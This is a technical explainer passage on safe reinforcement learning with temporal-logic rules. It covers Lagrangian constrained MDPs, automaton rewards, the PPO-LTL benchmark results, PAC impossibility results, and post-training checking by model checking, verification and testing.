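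Penalizing only the first violation fixes this. It requires knowing whether the agent has already broken the rule, which the monitor's state in the product MDP records. The first action then incurs one penalty, and the second incurs 0.3 of a penalty on average. If reaching the goal earns 1 point, any penalty above about 0.34 points leads to the right choice.

### Letting the training algorithm set the price

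The designer can state how much cost is acceptable instead of guessing a penalty. A constrained MDP (CMDP) is an MDP with a cost for each step as well as a reward. The task is to find the policy with the highest expected return J_R among those whose expected total cost J_C is at most a limit d. If the only cost is 1 for the first violation and there is no discounting, J_C is the violation probability, as it was for ProSh.

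The usual way to solve a CMDP is the Lagrangian method, which combines the two quantities into one objective,

J_R − λ(J_C − d),

where the multiplier λ is the current price of a unit of cost. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts for a batch of episodes, while the monitor reads the labels and charges a cost for each violation.
2. The software averages these costs to estimate J_C.
3. It changes the policy to increase the reward minus λ times the cost.
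4. It adds α(J_C − d) to λ, where α sets the speed of adjustment, and resets λ to zero if the result is negative.

The penalty weight λ therefore rises while the cost exceeds the limit and falls while the cost is below it. For the shortcut, the limit is 1%, α is 10,000, and λ starts at 50. We assume that the agent finds the best policy for the current λ in every round.

| Round | λ | Agent's choice | Collision rate | Change in λ |
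|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 50, 150, 250, 350, 450 | Shortcut | 2% | +100 each |
| 6 | 550 | Long way round | 0% | −100 |
| 7 | 450 | Shortcut | 2% | +100 |
| 8 | 550 | Long way round | 0% | −100 |

The algorithm finds a penalty close to 500 without anyone calculating it, but the agent exceeds the limit in each of the first five rounds, and λ never settles. From round 5 on, the collision rate averages 1%, as the designer asked, though no single policy has that rate. If training stops after round 7, the finished agent collides twice as often as the limit allows.

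Real training runs show the same problem. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that the policy violates its constraints if the multiplier reacts too slowly, and *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls oscillation a widely recognised difficulty even with a single multiplier. Some remedies come from control engineering. PID Lagrangian methods dampen the oscillation by also responding to the current excess cost and how fast it is changing. The method in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) estimates the disturbances that push the cost off target and compensates for them.

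A separate multiplier for each state would allow a large penalty near a wall and a small one on an open road. With many states, a neural network has to compute the multipliers, which makes the oscillation worse. The network may set the penalty too high for safe states near a hazard, or stop penalizing a dangerous state that the agent no longer visits.

### What a limit on expected cost permits

G(not collision) must hold on every run, whereas a CMDP limits an average over runs. With a limit of 0.01, an agent that crashes in one run out of a hundred still satisfies the constraint. *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2022) makes this objection to CMDPs and adds that a suitable limit can be hard to choose.

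Setting the limit to zero would close the gap in theory. Costs are never negative, so an average of zero means that collisions have probability zero. In practice, the multiplier can then never fall, because J_C − d is never negative, and every collision in training raises it. If the brakes can fail, no moving car can meet the limit, and the growing penalty eventually outweighs the reward. A limit of zero also doesn't guarantee that training will succeed. Nangue Tasse and colleagues gave two constrained algorithms this limit in simulated robot navigation tasks and reported that such methods still often broke the constraint.

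### Rewards built from the automaton

Another approach drops the separate cost and turns the formula itself into the reward. Logically constrained reinforcement learning, the method in *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate, 2023), translates the formula into an automaton that reads infinite traces. A trace satisfies the formula if it visits the automaton's accepting states infinitely often, and the agent earns a reward for reaching those states. An earlier version of the paper (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2019) stresses that this is not a CMDP method, because the return includes the rule and there is no second objective.

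Some formulas have several sets of accepting states. For example, a robot that must keep visiting both a blue zone and a green zone has to reach one set for each colour. The software lists the sets the robot hasn't reached yet, rewards the robot only for reaching those, and resets the list once the robot has reached them all. The robot therefore can't keep collecting rewards by staying in the blue zone.

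Hasanbeig and colleagues prove that for some discount factor close enough to 1, the policy with the highest return also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula. The agent needs the label of each state it reaches, but no model of the environment. The learned values also provide an estimate of that probability. However, the theorem gives no bound on how close to 1 the discount factor must be, and the researchers note that they cannot guarantee that a neural network finds the best policy.

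*Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) shows that ordinary discounting can also favour the wrong policy, however close the discount factor γ is to 1. Suppose action A always leads to a loop that visits an accepting state every second step. Action B has a 0.6 probability of leading to a loop that visits one at every step, and otherwise leads to a dead end. A is certain to satisfy the formula, but at γ = 0.99 it is worth about 50 and B is worth 60, because B's rewards come twice as often when it succeeds.

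Their remedy, eventual discounting, applies the discount factor only when the agent visits an accepting state. Time between visits costs nothing, so both loops are worth 100, and B's 40% chance of failure makes it the worse choice. (Hasanbeig and colleagues suggest a similar rule, with a discount only on steps that earn a reward.) The main theorem bounds how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best achievable probability:

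shortfall ≤ 2 · ln(1/γ) · O

O is the largest average number of visits to accepting states, across all policies, in runs that end up violating the formula. If the environment has finitely many states and actions, O is finite, and the shortfall disappears as γ approaches 1. With infinitely many possible policies, O may be infinite. In that case, some policies behave perfectly for an arbitrarily long time before failing.

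Eventual discounting does little for G(not collision). The monitor's OK state is accepting, so the agent visits an accepting state at every safe step, and the scheme reduces to ordinary discounting. At γ = 0.99, a policy that never crashes has a value of 100, and one that always crashes at step 500 has a value of 99.3. A learner with slightly inaccurate estimates could easily confuse the two. With O = 500, the bound on the shortfall is about 10, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 1% would require γ = 0.99999.

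### Obeying the rule first and earning reward second

The automaton's reward covers only the formula, but most designers also want a fast or economical agent. Voloshin and colleagues (2022) therefore look for the lowest-cost policy among those with the highest probability of satisfying the formula. Their algorithm samples every action in every state from a simulator and finds regions where the agent can stay forever while visiting accepting states. It then plans a low-cost route to such a region and a low-cost way to move within it.

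They prove that after a certain number of samples, the policy is close to the best possible in both respects, with a chosen confidence. The proof requires a known lower bound on the probability of every possible transition, for reasons the next section explains. The sample sizes are conservative. In a small Pacman game, the theory required about 350 samples per state-action pair for the first stage alone, but the algorithm found a good policy after 11. The method also needs a list of all the states, so a continuous environment must first be divided into cells.

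For neural networks, Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024), in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, add the two rewards together and weight the formula's share by λ. They prove that the best policy for the sum puts the formula first if

λ > (r_max − r_min) / (ε(1 − γ)),

where ε is the gap in formula reward between the policies that are best for the formula and the next best. This has the same shape as the penalty of Nangue Tasse and colleagues: the reward at stake, divided by the smallest difference in safety. It also has the same weakness, because nobody knows ε in advance. The researchers treat λ as a setting to tune, for example by raising it until the agent obeys.

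In one of their experiments, the agent had to tour three coloured zones repeatedly while avoiding a fourth, and it earned ordinary reward in some small purple areas. It received nothing for the formula until it had completed a whole tour by chance, so it learned to collect the purple reward and ignored the formula. Their method, CyclER, instead rewards each step of progress around the automaton, and it outperformed earlier reward-shaping methods in three simulated control domains. The problem arises when a formula requires something to happen eventually. A rule like G(not collision) doesn't cause it on its own, since the learner gets feedback on the rule at every step.

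### PPO-LTL in two simulators

*Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combines LTL monitors with the Lagrangian method. Its algorithm, PPO-LTL, builds on Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update. Each rule has its own automaton, a weight for its importance and a multiplier, λ. When the agent breaks a rule, the automaton emits a cost. PPO normally scores an action by how much better than average it does on reward, and favours actions with positive scores. PPO-LTL subtracts from that score the action's cost under each rule, also measured relative to the average and multiplied by the rule's λ.

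The paper proves that training converges to the neighbourhood of a stationary point, where small changes to the policy and the multiplier no longer help, but this result doesn't bound collisions. The part of the theorem about the constraint includes a term of the order of the largest possible excess cost. That term doesn't shrink with more training, so the theorem doesn't show that the cost ever falls to its limit.

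Meeting the limit might not mean much either. The theory defines expected cost as a discounted average over time steps. With γ = 0.99, a collision that costs 1 adds 0.01 to this average if it happens at the first step, and 0.00007 if it happens at step 500. A limit of 0.02 would permit one such collision in every run. (The experiments report the average cost per episode instead.)

The researchers tested two versions, A with a strict cost limit and B with a looser one. They used two environments, the driving simulator CARLA and ZonesEnv, in which a robot moves among coloured zones. The table shows the average and spread of results across three training runs.

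| Method | CARLA: collision rate | CARLA: share of route completed | ZonesEnv: wall-hit rate | ZonesEnv: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.262 ± 0.115 | 0.013 ± 0.008 | 3.7 ± 2.1% | 17.95 |
| PPO-LTL, version A | 0.143 ± 0.110 | 0.077 ± 0.107 | 4.3 ± 3.5% | 17.86 |
| PPO-LTL, version B | 0.170 ± 0.148 | 0.236 ± 0.037 | 4.7 ± 3.1% | 18.61 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.233 ± 0.089 | 0.077 ± 0.051 | 6.0 ± 2.0% | 23.23 |
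| PPO-Shielding | 0.267 ± 0.056 | 0.072 ± 0.036 | 12.0 ± 2.0% | 15.92 |
| PPO-Mask | 0.408 ± 0.058 | 0.010 ± 0.012 | 6.0 ± 2.0% | 10.14 |
| TIRL-PPO | 0.173 ± 0.129 | 0.083 ± 0.111 | Not tested | Not tested |
| TIRL-SAC | 0.336 ± 0.063 | 0.027 ± 0.011 | Not tested | Not tested |

Version A's collision rate in CARLA was 45% below that of plain PPO, but with three runs and such wide spreads, chance could easily produce that difference. In ZonesEnv, plain PPO hit walls slightly less often than either version of PPO-LTL, also a difference well within the spread. Zhang and colleagues argue that plain PPO and PPO-Lagrangian ignore the temporal rules in ZonesEnv. They report a cost of 56.98 for PPO-Lagrangian breaking those rules but no such figure for PPO-LTL, so readers can't compare the two.

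The firmest result is that version B got much farther along the route than plain PPO. But after 100,000 training steps, every agent in the table completed less than a quarter of its route on average.

Other figures in the paper make the drop in collisions harder to credit to the LTL rules. When the researchers removed the collision rule, the collision rate was 0.159, between the rates of the two full versions. The rate also didn't change steadily with the cost limit:

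| Cost limit | 0.001 | 0.02 (version A) | 0.05 | 0.1 (version B) | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision rate in CARLA | 0.229 | 0.143 | 0.273 | 0.170 | 0.395 |

Random variation between runs would explain this up-and-down pattern better than the limit would. Version A also exceeded its cost limit of 0.02, with a cost of 0.25. It averaged 154.3 collisions, compared with 8.0 for plain PPO, even though its episodes were much shorter (703 steps compared with 4,030). The paper doesn't explain how this fits with a lower collision rate.

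### What the shielding baseline lacked

PPO-Shielding collided about as often as plain PPO in CARLA and hit walls three times as often in ZonesEnv. A shield built from a correct model would have prevented these collisions. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work on shielding for this baseline, but they don't describe a vehicle model, an abstraction or a fallback action. They attribute its ZonesEnv results to trouble with continuous dynamics. That explanation would fit an abstraction that didn't cover how the robot moves, or a shield that looked only one step ahead.

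The paper describes PPO-Mask as acting only when danger is imminent, replacing the agent's action with one such as hard braking. Like the shield that blocked only immediate collisions, it intervenes too late, and it had the highest collision rate in CARLA.

The comparison therefore can't show that penalties work better than a properly constructed shield, but it does illustrate why such a shield is hard to build in practice. A sound shield for CARLA would need a model of the car's motion and of everything else on the road, and a way to locate the car in that model from its camera images. PPO-LTL needs only a program that reports whether a collision has occurred.

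### The case for soft methods

The strongest reason to use costs is that they require no model. The designer supplies the labelling function and the formulas, and the agent learns which actions lead to violations. Some methods do learn a model during training. Thomas and colleagues' agent predicts ten steps ahead and learns from predicted crashes as well as real ones. On four simulated robots that had to move without falling over, it earned competitive rewards with fewer violations than several model-free methods.

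Costs also add little computation. Training PPO-LTL took 4% longer than plain PPO in ZonesEnv and under 1% longer in CARLA, where the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. The added computation hardly depends on the size of the neural network, because the monitor uses only labels, not the policy itself. Each new rule adds another small automaton and multiplier, whereas a shield for several rules has to search their combined state space. If the agent can't satisfy all the rules at once, the weights still rank the violations by severity, while a strict shield permits no action and needs a fallback.

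However, the agent has to break the rule to learn it, either in the environment or in a learned model. A Lagrangian method also loses its signal as the agent improves. If a policy collides in one run out of a thousand, a batch of 100 runs contains no collision about 90% of the time. The estimated cost for that batch is zero, so with any limit above zero, the multiplier falls. This reduces the penalty for collisions even though the policy may still be too dangerous to use.

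## Can a learner ever be sure that it will never collide?

If an action causes a collision one time in a million, an agent can easily try it 100,000 times without seeing one. Its data then look the same as data from an environment where the action is harmless. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that this problem affects every learning algorithm. For a rule such as G(not collision), no amount of training fixed in advance guarantees a nearly optimal policy unless the learner already knows something about the environment.

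### What "probably approximately correct" means

A learner works from random samples, which may be unrepresentative, so no algorithm is guaranteed to find the best policy. The usual guarantee is that the algorithm is probably approximately correct (PAC). This means that after N samples, it has at least a 1 − δ probability of producing a policy whose probability of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best achievable. The designer chooses ε, the largest acceptable shortfall, and δ, the largest acceptable chance of exceeding it.

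The number N can depend on ε, δ, the formula and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, because the learner doesn't know them. The same N therefore has to work in every environment of a given size.

Suppose ε is 0.01, δ is 0.05 and some policy never collides. In at least 95% of training runs, a PAC learner must produce a policy that avoids collisions forever with probability at least 0.99. This guarantee covers only the finished policy, so the agent may collide any number of times during training. PAC algorithms exist for discounted rewards.

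### Two environments that look the same

The proof uses two environments, each with three states. The agent starts in state g and can take action a or b. In the first environment, a leads with probability p to a safe state h, and b leads with probability p to a bad state q, such as a collision. Otherwise the agent stays in g. Once it reaches h or q, it stays there forever. The second environment is the same except that a leads to q and b leads to h. The rule is G(not q), which means the agent must never reach q.

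In the first environment, always choosing a satisfies the rule with certainty. In the second, the same policy ends in q with probability 1, however small p is, because the agent keeps taking the risk forever. Any policy's satisfaction probabilities in the two environments add up to 1, since the action that finally takes the agent out of g leads to h in one environment and to q in the other. So no policy can do better than 50% in both, and the learner has to find out which environment it is in.

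The learner can tell which action is right only if it sees a transition out of g. The chance of seeing at least one in N trials is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is one in a million and N is 100,000, this chance is about 9.5%. In the other 90.5% of cases, the learner has seen only g and has to guess. If it guesses at random, it picks the right action about 55% of the time overall, far below the required 95%.

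Yang and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on the number of samples:

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

The table applies the bound with δ = 0.05.

| Probability p | Chance of a telling transition in 100,000 trials | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Over 99.99% | 23,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 63% | 230,000 |
| 1 in a million | 9.5% | 2.3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 0.01% | 2.3 billion |

A learner that knew p could look up the right row. If it doesn't know p, then whatever N it chooses, p will be too small for that N in some environment. A better simulator doesn't help, because the proof holds even if the learner can sample any action from any state.

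### Which rules the theorem covers

By the theorem, a PAC algorithm exists for an LTL formula if and only if the formula is finitary. A formula is finitary if there is a fixed H such that the first H labels always determine whether it is true. "No collision at positions 0 to 99" is finitary, but G(not collision), F goal and the water tank's valve rule are not.

The researchers extend the argument to every other formula by showing that each one has a trace whose outcome can still be reversed after any number of steps. For G(not collision), this is the trace of empty labels, since a collision can follow at any time. They then label the states of a similar pair of environments so that one of h and q continues the trace and the other reverses its outcome. A learner that could guarantee a good policy for the formula could also tell the two environments apart, which the bound rules out.

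At about the same time, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved a related result in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*. They showed that no PAC algorithm works for the whole class of safety rules, whereas the theorem of Yang and colleagues applies to each non-finitary formula separately. In their proof, they imagine running such an algorithm in an environment where neither of two actions ever does harm. They compare this environment with two others, where a different one of the two actions has a tiny risk of harm in each. The algorithm will probably get the same data in all three, but no policy is nearly optimal in both of the risky ones.

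Alur and colleagues attribute the difficulty to a lack of robustness. A small error in the transition probabilities has little effect on a discounted return, but raising the collision risk per step from zero to one in a billion can change the probability of satisfying G(not collision) from 1 to 0.

Yang and colleagues observed this effect with existing algorithms. They tested 15 combinations of reward scheme and learning algorithm on a grid world and on the small environment above, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a nearly optimal policy rose steeply as the environment became harder.

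The theorem shows that agents cannot guarantee they will learn a safe policy in every environment after a fixed number of samples. This is a worst-case result, so it does not imply that agents usually fail. It also does not rule out guarantees that cover a limited number of steps, rely on known dynamics or a known lower bound on the transition probabilities, or use a discounted version of the logic.

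### No collision for 1,000 steps

Suppose the designer asks only for 1,000 steps without a collision. If p is one in a million, an agent that always takes the wrong action collides during those steps with probability of about 0.1%. If the designer tolerates a 1% chance of collision, both actions are good enough, so it doesn't matter that the learner can't tell them apart.

The wrong action exceeds the tolerance only if p is above about 1 in 100,000. About 230,000 trials are enough for those values of p, and any guess is acceptable for smaller ones. The learner can therefore fix the number of trials without knowing p.

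| | No collision for 1,000 steps | No collision ever |
|---|---|---|
| LTL formula | 1,000 conditions joined by "and" | G(not collision) |
| Violation probability of the wrong action, p = 1 in a million | 0.1% | 100% |
| Values of p that matter at a 1% tolerance | Above about 1 in 100,000 | All above zero |
| Trials that suffice for every p, with δ = 0.05 | About 230,000 | No finite number |

The cost rises with the horizon. In this example, a promise of a million steps takes 1,000 times as many trials. For environments in general, Yang and colleagues give an upper bound that grows, apart from constants and logarithms, as

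|S||A|H³/ε² + |S|²|A|H⁴/ε,

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With 100 states, three actions, 1,000 steps and a 1% tolerance, the second term alone is 3 × 10¹⁸, before counting the monitor's states. The example shows that far fewer samples can be enough, but nobody could collect the number that the general guarantee calls for.

The guarantee also covers only the steps up to the horizon. A car that is one cell from the wall at top speed on the last step has kept the rule, even though it is about to crash. To keep the car safe after that point, the designer has to add a condition on the final state, such as the car being able to stop in time.

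### Knowing which transitions are possible

If the designer knows all the transition probabilities, software can compute the best policy for any LTL formula without learning anything more about safety. Often it is enough to know the graph, which shows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) points out that the set of states from which an agent can satisfy a formula with probability 1 depends only on the graph. For G(not collision), this set is the winning region that a shield computes. A shield can therefore guarantee that the agent never collides without contradicting the theorem, because its abstraction supplies information that no finite sample can.

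The learner can infer less from the graph when some risk is unavoidable. Suppose both actions in g can lead to h or q, but one usually leads to h and the other to q. Swapping the two actions' probabilities doesn't change the graph, so the learner has to observe transitions out of g to tell which action is which, and the time this takes still depends on p. Fu and Topcu's 2014 PAC algorithm uses a known graph, and the number of samples it needs also depends on how long the environment takes to settle into its long-run behaviour.

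### Knowing the smallest probability

Guarantees are also possible if the learner knows a lower bound on the probability of every possible transition. In the two-environment example, 2.3 million trials are enough if the learner knows that p is at least one in a million. The sampling algorithm of Voloshin and colleagues in the previous section relies on such a bound, and shields built on confidence intervals can use one too.

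The algorithm in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) relies on the recurrence time, which is roughly the number of steps after which a run has almost certainly settled into a set of states that it will never leave and has visited each of them twice. The algorithm treats rarely tried actions as if they led to success, which makes the agent explore. It stops once it has enough samples of every action that its current policy could take within the recurrence time.

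The number of samples grows only polynomially with the recurrence time, but the recurrence time may be very large. Perez and colleagues use the smallest transition probability to prove an upper bound on it. For ten states, a smallest probability of 0.1 and a tolerance of 0.1, this bound is about 600 billion steps.

Other algorithms use the same information more efficiently. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) presents one that estimates the probability of ever reaching a given set of states. It reports that earlier methods could need longer than the age of the universe for a handful of states, while the new algorithm often gave reasonably precise results within minutes. If time runs out, the algorithm returns the precision it has reached, which may be too low for the result to be useful.

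*Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani, 2024) gives a guarantee about the learning process as well as its outcome. Regret here is the gap between the best achievable probability of satisfying the formula and the current policy's probability, summed over all episodes. Under the paper's method, regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average per episode approaches zero. Individual policies may still be poor, even late in training. The method must be given the smallest transition probability in order to learn the transition graph.

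A learner can use a bound on time instead of a bound on probability. The *expected conditional distance* is the average number of steps to the goal in runs that reach it. If this average is at most 100, at least 99% of successful runs arrive within 10,000 steps, so a learner that tolerates a 1% error can ignore the rest. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) applies this idea to games.

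All these bounds have to come from outside the data. If an engineer assumes that no transition is rarer than one in 10,000 and a brake failure is in fact one in a million, the learner will probably never encounter the failure and will report a false guarantee. A bound may be easy to justify for a board game with dice, but much harder for a machine that can fail in ways nobody has listed.

### Making distant collisions count for less

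Discounted LTL changes what the formula means. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) studies a version in which each operator has a discount factor λ below 1. A trace that first breaks G(not collision) at step n scores 1 − λⁿ, and a trace that never breaks it scores 1. The paper proves that a PAC algorithm exists for every formula in this logic.

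The proof works because only a limited number of steps can change the score much. When λ is 0.99, whatever happens after step 459 changes the score by less than 0.01. Raising λ to 0.999 moves that cut-off to step 4,603.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) generalise this in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*. An objective is PAC-learnable if, for every tolerance, there is a number of steps after which the rest of the trace can change the score by no more than that tolerance. Their result covers geometric LTL, a logic from Littman and colleagues in which each operator expires after a random time.

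It also covers several schemes that turn a formula into discounted rewards, as long as the discount factor is fixed. This does not get around the original theorem, because the factor must be close enough to 1 to produce the best policy for the formula, and how close depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

Late collisions barely lower the score, as with eventual discounting in the previous section. In the two-environment example with λ at 0.99, always taking the wrong action scores about 0.9999 when p is one in a million, even though it is certain to cause a collision eventually. Like the 1,000-step rule, the discounted rule is learnable because very rare dangers count as acceptable under it.

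### Finding the best policy without knowing it

A learner may also train without a deadline. In 2021, Alur and colleagues left open whether any algorithm converges to the best policy for every LTL formula if training never stops. Palasamudram and colleagues credit Le and others with the first such algorithm, from 2024, and offer another that works in stages. At stage k, it assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least 1/2ᵏ, and it sets both ε and δ to 1/2ᵏ.

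If the rarest transition has a probability of one in a million, the assumption holds only from stage 20 on. From then on, stage k produces a nearly optimal policy with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. Once ε is smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best, any nearly optimal policy is exactly optimal.

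The agent therefore finds the best policy at some stage and keeps it from then on. But that stage depends on the probability of the rarest transition and on the gap between policies, and the agent knows neither. Its data may look as reassuring at stage 10 as at stage 30.

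## What can be established by checking an agent after training?

The impossibility theorem concerns a learner that must succeed in every environment. After training, an engineer can ask the narrower question of whether one fixed policy keeps the rule in one environment. The engineer can check this in three ways. A proof covers every run that a model of the environment allows, a test covers a sample of runs, and a log records violations while the agent is in use.

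Checking an agent after training does not prevent violations during training or correct the actions it examines. If a check shows that the car accelerates at (4, 2), the car will keep doing so until someone changes the policy or adds a shield. Pranger and Könighofer make this distinction between tools that verify policies and their own library, which enforces a rule while the agent runs.

### Model checking a fixed policy

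An MDP leaves the choice of action open. Fixing a policy settles that choice in every state and turns the MDP into a Markov chain, in which the current state alone determines the probability of each next state. A model checker, a program that analyses all of a model's possible behaviour, can then compute the probability that a run ever breaks the rule.

Suppose the car's brakes fail one time in ten, and training has produced a policy that holds speed at (6, 2) and brakes at every later step. From (6, 2) this policy can reach only 11 states, including (6, 2) itself. Write x(s) for the probability of a crash from state s, and π(s) for the policy's action there. The model checker solves

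x(s) = Σ P(s, π(s), s′) · x(s′),

where x is 1 in the wall and 0 once the car is parked.

| State | Action | If the brakes work | If the brakes fail | Crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Brake | Parked | Wall | 0.1 |
| (2, 1) | Brake | Parked | (1, 1) | 0.01 |
| (3, 1) | Brake | Parked | (2, 1) | 0.001 |
| (2, 2) | Brake | (1, 1) | Wall | 0.19 |
| (4, 2) | Brake | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | 0.0199 |
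| (6, 2) | Hold | (4, 2) | (4, 2) | 0.0199 |

The policy therefore violates G(not collision) with a probability of about 2%. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) points out that checking the whole MDP yields only bounds on what any policy could do. For the car, those bounds are 0.2% for the safest policy and 100% for the least safe, so checking the MDP would not have revealed the 2% figure.

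If the policy picks actions at random, the chain has to include every action it might pick. Suppose it brakes at (4, 2) 95% of the time and accelerates otherwise. A chain built from the most likely action alone still gives 2%, but the true figure is 6.9%.

*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) automated this check for neural-network policies. Starting from the initial state, the tool queries the network for its action, adds only the states that action can lead to, and repeats this for each new state. It then passes the finished chain to the model checker Storm. The network can have any architecture, because the tool only queries it.

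The number of states still limits what can be checked. In a benchmark where the agent had to avoid two obstacles on a 10 × 10 grid, the full model had 119 million transitions, and Storm ran out of memory on a laptop with 8 GB. The policy's chain had 29 million transitions and fitted in memory. Checking the policy's chain also worked on an 11 × 11 grid, but not on a 12 × 12 grid.

*COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applies its tool to an agent that plans the maintenance of three bridges over 20 years. Under the trained policy, the probability that a bridge fails is 3.55%, although another policy in the same model avoids failure altogether. The check took 51 seconds and covered 27,856 states, compared with 156,579 in the full model. It also found an 11.9% chance that some bridge would reach a critical condition, which gives an engineer an earlier warning than the failure rate does.

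These percentages are exact for the model, but Gross made up some of the deterioration probabilities, so they are weak evidence about real bridges. An error in a model can also produce a proportionally larger error in the result. If the car's brakes fail two times in ten instead of one, the crash probability of the policy in the table nearly quadruples, from 2% to 7.8%.

The tool requires discrete states and actions, and a policy without memory. To check a rule about history, such as the water tank's three-second rule, the engineer has to combine the chain with the monitor, as in the product MDP, and check the result.

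### Verifying a network over regions of states

A robot that measures distances as real numbers has infinitely many states, so no program can check them one by one. Neural-network verification instead checks a whole region of states at once. In the basic problem described by Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, the engineer specifies a region of inputs and the outputs that would be unsafe there, and the verifier determines whether any input in the region leads to an unsafe output.

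For a car with reliable brakes, the region could be every distance from 2 up to 4 cells at speed 2, where only braking is safe. If the verifier finds a distance at which the network holds or accelerates, it returns that distance as a counterexample. Otherwise it has proved that the network brakes throughout the region.

Some verifiers run an exact search for a counterexample. This problem is NP-hard, and the search time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Other verifiers compute outer bounds on the network's possible outputs for the region. If these bounds exclude the unsafe outputs, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the network may still be safe, so the verifier splits the region into smaller parts, which give tighter bounds, and checks each part.

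Marzari and colleagues call this a step-wise check because it concerns single decisions. A check that looks only for immediate collisions has the same flaw as the naive shield and passes a policy that accelerates at (6, 2). To prove G(not collision), the engineer has to first compute the winning region and then verify that the network picks a permitted action everywhere in it. As with a shield, this guarantee depends on a correct model.

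Multi-step verification starts with the set of possible initial states and computes a set that contains every state the policy and environment could reach in one step, then in two, and so on. If none of these sets touches the wall, the policy is safe for the number of steps checked. If a further step also adds no new states, the policy is safe forever. This method doesn't need the winning region.

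Each step's limits are slightly too wide, and the excess builds up, so over a long horizon the computed set may reach the wall even if no real run does. Larger networks make this worse. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) puts the practical size for this kind of analysis at hundreds of neurons and calls direct verification of planners with millions intractable.

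He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, kept the hidden layers of their network to 26 units so they could verify it. For each state the robot visited, their software computed guaranteed limits on the network's action under small sensor errors. It then simulated nine actions within those limits for one control interval and checked for collisions. This took about 2.5 seconds per state.

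The researchers note that this procedure doesn't prove that whole runs are safe. When they moved the policy from simulation to a real robot, about 99% of states still passed, but the share of runs with a collision rose from 1.7% to 8%. Even in simulated runs that ended in a collision, 94% of the states passed.

### How much a clean test record proves

Testing needs no access to the network and no model with known probabilities. The engineer runs the policy for n episodes and counts violations. If the chance of a violation in one episode is p, and the episodes are independent, all n are clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability drops to 5%:

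p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

| Clean episodes | 95% upper bound on the violation rate | Chance of a violation in 1,000 more episodes at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 95% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 9.5% |
| 300,000 | 0.0010% | 1.0% |

After 3,000 episodes without a violation, the engineer can be 95% confident that the violation rate is at most about 0.1% per episode, though it may be much lower. At a rate of 0.1%, the probability of at least one violation in the next 1,000 episodes would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

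*SMC-ES* (2026) uses a procedure of this kind to check control policies. The user chooses a tolerated violation probability ε and an error probability δ. The procedure returns counterexamples if it finds any. Otherwise, the violation probability is at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ. With simple random sampling, ε = 0.1% and δ = 5% require 2,995 episodes without a violation.

The bound applies only to the conditions the engineer sampled. If every test starts the car at least ten cells from the wall, the bound doesn't cover cars that start closer. A thousand episodes on the same road in the same weather also provide less information than the formula assumes, because they tend to succeed or fail together. The bound is also limited to the tested episode length, so if the test episodes were 500 steps long, it doesn't cover step 501.

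The test episodes must also play no part in choosing the agent. Suppose a team trains 250 agents that each violate the rule in 1% of episodes, and tests each agent 100 times. About 90 of them will show no violations by luck. If the team picks one of these, it has to test that agent again on new episodes. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) draws its test states independently of both training and model selection.

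### Searching for failures

Random testing is unlikely to find a rare failure. If the brakes fail one time in a thousand, the policy that holds at (6, 2) crashes about once in 500,000 runs. Falsification is a search for such a run. The software scores each simulated run by how close it came to breaking the rule, for example by the smallest distance to the wall. It then changes the starting state or the disturbances to lower the score. If the software can choose when the brakes fail, it soon finds that brake failures at (4, 2) and (2, 2) make the car hit the wall.

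A counterexample proves that the policy can break the rule in the simulator, but it doesn't show how often this would happen. A search that finds no counterexample proves little, because it has not covered every run and can easily miss a small group of failures surrounded by runs with good scores. The 3/n bound doesn't apply to such a search, because the software chose the runs instead of drawing them at random from the conditions of use.

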